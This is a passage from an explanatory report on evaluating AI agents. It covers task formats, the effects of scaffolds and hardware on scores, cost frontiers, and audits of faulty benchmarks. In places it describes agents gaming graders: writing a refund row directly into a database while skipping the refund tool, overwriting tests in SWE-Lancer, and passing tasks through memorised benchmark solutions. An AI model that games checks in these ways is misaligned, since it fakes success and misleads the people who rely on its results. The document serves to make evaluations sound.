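refunds=$(sqlite3 /shop/shop.db "SELECT order_id, cents FROM refunds")
if [ "$refunds" = "4417|4800" ]; then reward=1; else reward=0; fi
echo "$reward" > /logs/verifier/reward.txt
```

It gives a reward of 1 if the refunds table contains exactly one row, for $48 on order 4417. In Inspect, the same task is a Python program. The version below leaves out the import lines, the customer's message (`REQUEST`) and the code for the three tools:

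```python
@scorer(metrics=[accuracy(), stderr()])
def refunds_match():
    async def score(state, target):
        result = await sandbox().exec(
            ["sqlite3", "/shop/shop.db",
             "SELECT order_id, cents FROM refunds"])
        correct = result.stdout.strip() == target.text
        return Score(value=CORRECT if correct else INCORRECT)
    return score

@task
def refund_kettle():
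    return Task(
        dataset=[Sample(input=REQUEST, target="4417|4800")],
        solver=react(tools=[lookup_order(), read_policy(), issue_refund()]),
        scorer=refunds_match(),
        sandbox="docker",
        epochs=5,
    )
```

Both graders run the same database query, though a full version would also check the other tables and the transcript. The main difference is that the Inspect program includes an agent, while the Harbor folder doesn't, so the tester chooses one when starting the job. The Inspect agent here is a standard loop called `react` with three tools, but testers can substitute another.

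This affects what the test measures. A coding agent in Harbor usually has a command line inside the container, so it could write a row directly into the refunds table without using the refund tool, and the grader would still pass the agent. In the Inspect version, the agent has only the shop's three tools and a tool for submitting its answer. To prevent the shortcut in Harbor, the shop could put the database in a second container that the agent can reach only through the shop's tools.

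Inspect's model graders need a similar check. Its standard fact-checking grader has the model under test grade its own answers unless the tester names another model.

### What moves between platforms

A Harbor task is fairly easy to move to another platform because it consists of ordinary files and does not depend on Harbor's code. NVIDIA supports the format on its own platform, and Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* uses the tasks to train models. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* describes a converter to Inspect. The instruction becomes the input, the test script becomes the scorer, and the reference solution becomes an agent that runs it. The names can be confusing because a Harbor "task" becomes an Inspect "sample" and a Harbor "dataset" becomes an Inspect "task".

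The converter from Harbor to Inspect ignores some settings, including the agent's time limit. A task shown in Quesma's *The Anatomy of a Harbor Task* has a limit of 900 seconds, but in Inspect that agent could keep working past it unless the tester set a new limit. Converting an Inspect program to Harbor would take more work, because somebody would have to separate the task from the Python code for the tools and the agent.

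Transcripts are harder to exchange because each platform has its own format. Harbor's ATIF, now at version 1.8, records every message, tool call and result in order, and Harbor converts the logs of Claude Code, Codex and several other agents into it. Inspect uses its own log format. OpenTelemetry is the most likely to become the common standard for production traces, but its rules for AI agents are unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that these rules moved to a separate repository in June and had no official release by August 21. If a field name changes, the shop's search for failed refund calls may return nothing even though the calls are still failing.

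In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) present a shared format for evaluation results. They found 31 reporting formats across results for more than 22,000 models. Their format records who ran a test and with which settings, requires the name of the evaluation software (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026), and can include full agent transcripts. Their converters for Inspect and two other harnesses make results easier to compare, but cannot restore settings that nobody recorded.

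### Why the same tasks can score differently

Batzner and colleagues cite two published scores for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test: 63.7 and 48.8. The gap came from the evaluation harnesses. An agent test has many more settings that can differ:

- **Memory limits.** Anthropic traced a difference in Terminal-Bench scores to the way two sandbox systems enforced the same limits. Its own system killed a container as soon as it exceeded its memory allocation, even for a moment.
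- **Turn limits.** Inspect counts every message, including tool results. A limit of 100 messages therefore allows about half as many turns as a limit of 100 steps on a platform that counts each reply and its tool result as one step.
- **Long tool results.** Inspect shortens tool output to 16 kilobytes by default. If the refund policy is longer than that, the agent may never see the clause it needs.
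- **Crashes.** One platform may repeat a crashed trial, while another gives it a score of zero.

People who adapt a benchmark for Harbor are supposed to run the same agent on the original and adapted versions and check that the scores match. Edwards's *RExBench* reports this comparison for two research tasks, with three runs of each task in each version. One task had a 100% success rate in both. The other had 100% in Harbor and 67% in the original, a difference of one run that could easily be chance. A team that changes platforms should run its current agent on both and compare the results task by task before using old scores as a baseline.

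### How many teams run such tests

LangChain surveyed 1,340 people between November 18 and December 2, 2025, for its *State of Agent Engineering* report. About 52% said their organisation ran offline evaluations, which test agents on a prepared set of cases, and 37% said it ran online evaluations, which grade live use. Nearly 30% did not evaluate their agents at all. By contrast, 89% had some way of monitoring what their agents did.

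Among those with agents in production, 45% ran online evaluations and 23% did no evaluation. Human review (60%) was slightly more common than model judges (53%).

LangChain ran the survey and sells LangSmith, so it benefits if companies believe they are behind on evaluation. People who answer a survey from an agent-software company probably know more about these tools than most. Of the respondents, 63% worked in technology and about half were at companies with fewer than 100 people. The share of all companies that tested their agents at the time could therefore have been lower than the survey's 52%. That figure also includes any kind of offline evaluation, so a team with five test questions counts the same as one that runs 300 isolated trials before each release.

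### What the shop still has to supply

A platform can run a broken task without detecting the fault. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a collection of 82 difficult tasks, was drawn from 6,627 candidates in 54 benchmarks that already ran in Harbor. Human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In one benchmark, the environment never triggered the events that its tasks depended on, so every trial timed out whatever the agent did, and Harbor would record only a series of failures.

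A platform also cannot determine what the refund agent should do. If the testers mistakenly count the 30 days from the order date, Harbor and Inspect will both fail an agent that correctly refunds the toaster. LangSmith may then report a regression when the shop fixes the agent's instructions.

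## Does a leaderboard rank the model, its scaffold or the hardware?

Most public leaderboards list agents by model name, but one model can have several scores on the same benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic measured about 81% for the same model with a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard gives it 83.4% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark team's scaffold. These scores span almost ten points, about twice the gap between the first and third models on that leaderboard.

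A score listed under one model's name can include work done by another. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but R&D World lists them at 84.3% and 88.0%. When Fable's safety classifier detects a risk, the older Opus 4.8 takes over for the rest of the run. An agent benchmark therefore scores a whole system, including the model, its settings and safeguards, the scaffold, and the machine the agent works on.

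### How much difference the scaffold makes

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested models, scaffolds and benchmarks together. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Before this, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of those models in the same scaffold.

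Scaffolds built for one benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one, scoring higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct, so the choice of scaffold could decide which company came first. BrowserUse with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171, for scores two points apart. Because the models also differ, the scaffold alone may not account for the ninefold difference in cost.

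Kapoor and colleagues also compared low or no reasoning with high reasoning. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. If more reasoning made no difference, about half the comparisons would turn out that way by chance, so the result suggests little benefit rather than harm. For the Claude models, the high setting was 4,096 tokens of reasoning, which is modest by current standards.

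Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared scaffolds while keeping the model fixed. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in each of three scaffolds: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Each combination attempted the same 50 command-line tasks once. For a given model, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, and all but the largest gap could easily be chance. Token use differed much more. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. These figures include the tokens used in failed runs.

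The scaffolds also failed in different ways, whichever model they ran. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or used up its 40 turns, and OpenCode, which had no turn limit, more often ran out of time. Users have to check an agent's work more carefully if it submits wrong solutions than if it gives up.

Testers also need to rerun the same combination to tell whether a gap comes from the scaffold or from luck. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, did this with seven models in three scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically changed the result on 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model changed the result on 26%. No scaffold was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code,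 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

Some pairings of model and scaffold did show large differences. On the easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode does not prompt a model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. Thirty-four of its runs ended that way, and all but one failed. On the hard tasks, however, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

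*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models in mini-SWE-agent and three other scaffolds. No model scored higher in those three than in mini-SWE-agent, and one, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 29 points lower in Codex CLI.

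The scaffold seems to matter most when it suits the model or task poorly, which may explain why Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench when Claude Code replaced the original scaffold. Liu and Han, by contrast, compared three established coding tools on the work they were made for. They also cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so some of the apparent effect of a scaffold may come from how carefully testers set it up.

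Liu and Han found smaller differences in cost than Vats and Golev did. For some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. Vats and Golev's factor of 40 may partly come from how the scaffolds count tokens, which they name as one likely cause. Goose's total with Qwen averages about 750 tokens per turn. A model normally receives the whole conversation again at every turn, together with the instructions and tool descriptions. The instructions and tool descriptions alone take about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, the lightest scaffold that Liu and Han tested, and 16,600 in Claude Code. Goose may therefore leave out repeated text that the other scaffolds count.

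### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each?

A benchmark can run every model in one common scaffold or let each model use the one that suits it best. Terminal-Bench built Terminus for the first purpose, because some agents, such as Claude Code, did not support every model. Terminus is deliberately simple: the model gets a terminal and sends keystrokes to it. The leaderboard for version 2.1 includes six models that ran both in Terminus 2 and in their maker's own tool:

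| Model | Maker's own tool | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 swap places, but their scores are close enough in both columns that this could be chance. Gemini 3 Pro scores eight points higher in Terminus 2 than in Google's own tool, and rises from sixth place to fourth.

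Using the same scaffold for every model makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models, but a simple scaffold can still favour some of them. For example, mini-SWE-agent never shortens a long conversation. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 runs ended because the conversation exceeded the model's context limit, compared with at most one in the other two scaffolds. The model probably lost few passes this way, because it failed most of those tasks in the other scaffolds too.

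Letting each model use its best scaffold shows more clearly what customers can get, but it also rewards makers for tuning their scaffold to the benchmark. Choosing the best of several results also inflates the score. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page lists each model only with its best-scoring scaffold. Suppose a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as Bjarnason and colleagues typically found on SWE-bench Verified. The best of five identical submissions would then average about 1.7 points above the true score, while a model with only one submission would get no such boost.

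*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) accepts either using a common scaffold or testing every model in every scaffold. The second option would reveal pairings like those Liu and Han found, but it multiplies the number of test runs.

Even testers who treat all models alike can rank them differently. On Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard*, where the top models all ran in Terminus 2, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.0%. Artificial Analysis put Fable 5.1 ahead on the same version of the benchmark, by 91.4% to 89.9%.

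The shop will run its refund agent in its own scaffold, so a ranking based on a common scaffold is probably the better guide to which models to try. The shop can then test two or three of them with its own tools. A company buying a finished coding agent should look at the scores for that product.

### When the hardware changes the score

Coding agents install software and run programs, so their scores also depend on the machine. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Anthropic's system had killed containers over brief spikes in memory use because it set their guaranteed memory and their upper limit to the same amount. To see how much this mattered, the company ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six settings,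 from strict limits to none. The results for three of them were:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, prevented crashes, but most of the runs that no longer crashed still failed the task. Beyond that, the score rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the agent could now solve tasks that it could not solve before.

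One of the tasks, fitting a type of statistical model known as a Bayesian network, shows how this happens. Some models begin by installing several large data-science libraries. This works when memory is plentiful, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before the model has written any solution code. Other models implement the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. Strict limits therefore favour agents that use few resources, while generous limits favour agents that make good use of extra resources. Either can be reasonable to test, but a score under one setting does not predict the score under the other.

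The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and increasing memory to five times the baseline raised the score by 1.54 points. The company also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure this.

Anthropic advises readers to doubt a lead of less than three points unless the testers have documented and matched the settings. Even with matched settings, a three-point lead may be within the margin of error. Entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard have margins of error of about 2.4 points, so the difference between two such scores has a margin of about 3.4 points (√2 × 2.4).

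The experiment does not show how often hardware changes the order of competing models. Much of the effect should cancel out if every model runs on the same machines, but some may remain because the effect was larger for some Claude models than for others. Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed resources and the resource limit separately, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. Terminal-Bench used the same method to calibrate resources for version 4.0.

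### Comparing success and cost

A ranking by success rate alone puts the highest-scoring agent first even if it costs ten times as much as one that scores a point lower. Testers can instead plot each agent's success rate against its cost. One agent *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The agents that no other agent dominates form the *Pareto frontier*.

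The four highest-scoring agents on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard on Snorkel AI's site, as it stood in autumn 2026, make a convenient example:

| Agent | Success rate | Cost of the full run | Tokens | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 64.8% | $4,700 | 8.0 billion | None |
| Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code | 61.8% | $7,300 | 19.4 billion | Opus 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 58.2% | $3,300 | 1.5 billion | GPT-6.1 Sol |
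| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 58.2% | $600 | 1.5 billion | None |

Sonnet 5.5 costs more than Opus 5.5 and solves fewer tasks. GPT-6 Astra has the same success rate as GPT-6.1 Sol but costs more than five times as much. That leaves Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on the frontier of cost and success rate. Opus 5.5's success rate is 6.6 percentage points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol's, but each success costs about seven times as much.

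A user can also split the tasks at random between the two remaining agents, and an even split would give a success rate of 61.5% for $2,650. Kapoor and colleagues therefore draw the frontier with straight lines between agents. These lines can rule out an agent that no single rival dominates. For example, an agent that scored 59% for $4,000 would be cheaper than Opus 5.5 and score higher than GPT-6.1 Sol, but a mixture of those two would score about 64% for the same money.

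The frontier depends on prices, which can change quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell 80% after its release. Counting tokens avoids this but can give a different frontier. In the table, GPT-6 Astra returns to the frontier when tokens are counted, because it used as few as GPT-6.1 Sol. Costs also vary between tests. Opus 5.5 cost $0.50 per task and GPT-6 Astra $1.34 on the Vals AI leaderboard, but Opus 5.5 was the more expensive of the two on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The tasks and scaffolds both differed, so either could be the reason.

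Being on the frontier is not a recommendation in itself, because the cheapest agent is always on it unless another does better for the same price. In the study by Kapoor and colleagues, the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier for seven of nine benchmarks, while the most expensive run was on it for only one. To choose between the agents on the frontier, a buyer also needs to know what a failure costs:

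expected cost per request = cost of running the agent + (1 − success rate) × cost of a failure

Suppose one refund agent succeeds 90% of the time and costs $0.05 per request, and another succeeds 94% of the time and costs $0.35. If staff can fix a failed request for $5, the first agent is cheaper, at an average of $0.55 per request compared with $0.65. If each failure costs $10, the second is cheaper, at $0.95 compared with $1.05. The two agents cost the same when a failure costs $7.50.

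Time may matter too. On Microsoft's *Bug Fixing* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.7 had a success rate of 67.9% in Claude Code, at an average of 493 seconds per task, and 65.9% in GitHub Copilot, at 245 seconds. A customer waiting in a chat would notice the difference in time more than the two-point difference in success rate.

### What a result has to disclose

Readers can compare two results only if they know what differed between the tests. The table lists what a tester should report and applies the list to Opus 5.5's score of 64.8% on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard.

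| What to report | Why it matters | Opus 5.5's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model, provider and reasoning effort | Some providers serve compressed versions under the same name | Model and "max" effort given, but not the provider |
| Safeguards | Another model may take over during a run | Not given |
| Scaffold, version and settings | A new release can change success and cost | Claude Code, without a version |
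| Benchmark version | Tasks and graders change | 4.0.0, with the command to run it |
| Hardware and time limits | They affect which solutions work | Set in the public task files, but the entry does not say how the sandbox enforced them |
| Trials and margin of error | A small lead may be luck | ±3.1 points, without the number of trials |
| Crashes and refusals | Testers may count them differently | Not given |
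| Cost and tokens | A higher score may cost too much | Both given for the full run |

Readers may be able to fill some of the gaps from the run records on Harbor's website. A record for the older Opus 4.7, for instance, gives the version of Claude Code, the number of trials, the type of error, and the tokens and cost for each task.

Opus 5.5 is easiest to compare with Sonnet 5.5, which ran in the same scaffold at the same effort setting. The three-point gap between them therefore mainly reflects the models, though it is small enough to be chance. GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, so its 6.6-point deficit could come from the model, the scaffold or both.

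Kimi K3.1 Pro's 67.2%, from Artificial Analysis, is 2.4 points higher than Opus 5.5's score, but the two scores do not show which model is better. The gap is below Anthropic's three-point threshold. Also, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, with three attempts per task, at most 500 steps and, unlike Claude Code, no shortening of long conversations.

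## How often are benchmark tasks and graders faulty?

A comparison between agents also depends on the tasks and graders being sound. Zhu and colleagues based their Agentic Benchmark Checklist for testers on two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill the task targets. *Outcome validity* means that an agent passes if and only if it has done the task.

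A refund scenario fails the first condition if order 4417 is missing from the test database, because no agent can issue the refund. It fails the second if the grader only counts rows in the refunds table, because a refund on somebody else's order also passes.

### The checklist and ten popular benchmarks

Several of the checklist's checks on tasks match Anthropic's advice, such as clean starting states, reference solutions and a closer look at tasks that agents always fail. The checklist also asks testers to state tool versions, stop a run if an outside service fails, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and freeze the environment when they release the benchmark. If agents pass only the hard tasks, there may be a shortcut.

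The checks on graders depend on the type of grader. A grader that looks for an expected phrase should not reward an agent that lists every possible answer. If a grader runs program tests, people should review them and measure how much of the code they cover. Another 13 checks concern reporting, such as whether the benchmark's makers published the score of an agent that does nothing useful.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks that leading AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025. Seven failed on task validity, seven failed on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. These counts do not show how many tasks were faulty, because a benchmark can fail a condition through a single flaw. The effect on scores varied widely:

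| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible requests | Up to 38 points too high |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Graders ignore irrelevant extra text and accept some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
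| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Websites changed after the release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |
| SWE-Lancer, paid programming jobs | Agents can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% without solving a task |

The fault in τ-bench comes from requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, which make up 38% of the airline tasks. An agent that returns empty messages passes all of them because it leaves the database unchanged, and it scores higher than the GPT-4o agent that Zhu and colleagues compared it with. A score of 38% on the airline tasks is therefore not evidence of skill.

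Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent sends the database a command to pause if some condition is true, and uses the delay to tell whether it is. The grader gave credit whenever the word SLEEP appeared in the database log, even if the database never executed the command. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

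A second fault was in the grader for an attack in which the agent must trick the application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted the server, so the agent could pass by contacting it directly over the network they shared. The team became suspicious when agents succeeded at this attack in every mock run. After the team blocked direct access, success rates fell by 10%.

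### Wrong answers in τ-bench

The airline tasks in τ-bench had other faults besides the one with refusals. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every task by hand for *SABER* and found expected answers that broke the airline's policy. For example, the policy allows a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking. In one task the customer wants neither, but the answer key includes a $150 certificate. In a shop task, the expected "exchange" replaces an item with an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids.

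Other tasks leave out details that affect the grade. For example, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one. Cuadron and colleagues counted missing details of this kind in 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, had two language models read failed runs and then checked every task themselves. They found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Nine answers contradicted the policy, eight instructions were ambiguous, and eight tasks had errors in the database, tools or grading. One tool, for instance, charged for a cabin upgrade without changing the cabin. They discovered only afterwards that Cuadron and colleagues had already flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the same ones.

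Each review therefore flagged about half the tasks, but only 40% were flagged by both, and 58% by at least one. The language models found nearly all the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues judged faulty, but about a third of GPT-5's 35 flags and a quarter of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 33 were false alarms.

When Kirgis and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They dropped half the tasks, so the average on those must have been 1.6%. Some of the rise may have occurred because they began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average whether or not they are faulty. But they identified a specific fault in each dropped task, and the other team had independently found most of them.

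Cuadron and colleagues repaired the tasks instead of dropping them, and tested three models on both versions:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first on the airline tasks after the tasks were corrected. The six-point spread between models on the original tasks could easily be chance, since each model attempted only 50 tasks, three times each. On the corrected tasks, the spread is 20 points. The corrections also made many instructions clearer, so some of the gain may come from easier tasks.

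Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faults limited airline scores to about 70%. Agents could still pass some faulty tasks, for example when the simulated customer happened to choose the right card. This limit probably explains why Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 tied on τ²-bench's airline tasks, which inherited the faults, until Anthropic corrected them. On Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the 26 airline tasks without known faults, the top agent passes 83.1%.

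### Tests that are too narrow or too wide

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses the developers' own tests to grade bug fixes in 12 open-source Python projects. Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. It published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard coding benchmark for new models.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs of the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

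In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too *narrow*, meaning they accepted only one way of writing a correct fix. In one problem, the agent has to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, show type hints in its diagrams. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function the developers added in their own solution. The bug report given to the agent doesn't include that name, so a working fix that uses a different name fails with an import error.

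In another 18.8%, the tests were too *wide*, meaning they checked for work the description didn't ask for. For example, a change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems in one function. The task describes only the third, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model struggled with. The 82 problems found faulty make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. An agent that failed those 82 and solved the rest would score 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that score. The true share of faulty problems could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

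This limit is not strict, however. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case using knowledge of the project's later versions. OpenAI concluded that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, so it stopped reporting them and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### The recommendation that OpenAI withdrew

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Within eight months, the top score on the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken.

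The audit began with an automated filter that analyzed each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the project's code, ran the tests and studied how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

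OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

- **Overly strict tests** reject correct solutions because of details that the instructions do not specify.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

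The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI does not report a closer review of the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so the total excludes any faults the filter missed.

The best model scored 80.3%, which would not have been possible if 30% of the tasks were impossible, so it must have passed many of the broken tasks. The engineers counted 482 sound tasks, and a score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so at least 105 passes were on broken tasks. Low-coverage tests can account for about 69 of these. In the other cases, the model may have chosen the same function name as the developers by following the project's conventions, or it may have already known the solution.

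An independent auditor warned against SWE-bench Pro the day after OpenAI recommended it. In a random sample of 100 tasks, the most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. For example, one task asks the agent to let people register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but every test supplies an email address. A worse case involves Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Its developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and later corrected the mistake. The benchmark uses the tests from before the correction, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

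### Datacurve's audit and DeepSWE

In May 2026, the start-up Datacurve published another audit of SWE-bench Pro together with its own benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task. A language model judged whether each solution worked. On SWE-bench Pro, the graders passed a wrong solution in 8.5% of trials and failed a correct one in 24%, so about a third of the verdicts were wrong. On DeepSWE, these rates were 0.3% and 1.1%.

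(VentureBeat also describes the 24% as the share of *correct solutions* that the graders rejected. The two figures add up to a third of all trials only if both are shares of all trials.)

DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and did not submit the solutions to the projects, so they should not be in training data. It also wrote the tests by hand to check what the software does rather than how the agent wrote it. The solutions add 668 lines on average, compared with 120 in SWE-bench Pro. Model scores range over 70 points, compared with 30 on SWE-bench Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. Better graders may explain part of the wider range, but the longer tasks probably explain much of it.

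Within days, Kim ran each task's reference solution through that task's grader (*Auditing DeepSWE*, 2026). All 113 failed at first because the testing machine lacked software that the harness needed. After Kim installed it, four still failed, even when run alone. The cause could be a faulty task, an unreliable test or a change in outside software. The check took less than an hour and cost under a dollar. Datacurve's own sample could have missed all four failing tasks, because a random sample of 30 of the 113 tasks has about a 29% chance of including none of them.

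Datacurve released a revised version in June. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) describes how the company removed unreliable tests, dealt with changes in outside software, and moved the grading to a separate container. The top models stayed in the same order, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37% and overtook Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fell from 32% to 30%. Some of these shifts may be ordinary variation between runs.

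### Why the audits give different figures

| Audit | What the figure counts | Sample | Who judged | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and colleagues, τ-bench airline | Tasks | All 50 | The researchers | 48% |
| Kirgis and colleagues, τ-bench airline | Tasks | All 50 | The researchers, after two models | 50% |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | Tasks | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | Six or more engineers per task | 59.4% |
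| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | Tasks | All 731 filtered, 286 reviewed | AI agents with a researcher, or five engineers per task | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Datacurve, SWE-bench Pro | Trials | 30 random tasks, 30 trials each | A language model | About 33% |
| Kim, DeepSWE | Reference solutions that fail | All 113 | The benchmark's own tests | 3.5% |

The highest figure for a coding benchmark comes from the most selective sample. The faulty tasks in that sample make up 16.4% of all of SWE-bench Verified. Kim's figure is the lowest partly because the check detects only one kind of fault. It misses tests that are too narrow, because the reference solution's author wrote them to fit that solution, so the solution always passes.

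The two estimates of about a third for SWE-bench Pro don't confirm each other, because one is a share of tasks and the other is a share of trials. A task with an unfair test gives a wrong verdict only when the agent's solution is correct, since an incorrect solution should fail anyway. By the engineers' count, about 25% of the tasks had faults other than low coverage. Graders could then reject correct solutions in 24% of all trials only if nearly every attempt at those tasks was correct, which is hard to believe.

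Datacurve's figure therefore seems high, for several possible reasons. It covers only 30 tasks, and trials of the same task tend to share the same fault, so its margin of error could be as wide as 17 points either way. The language model may have accepted solutions that did not work, as model judges often do. OpenAI's filter may also have missed some broken tasks. A second independent reviewer, who checked all of SWE-bench Pro, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, which is closer to OpenAI's result.

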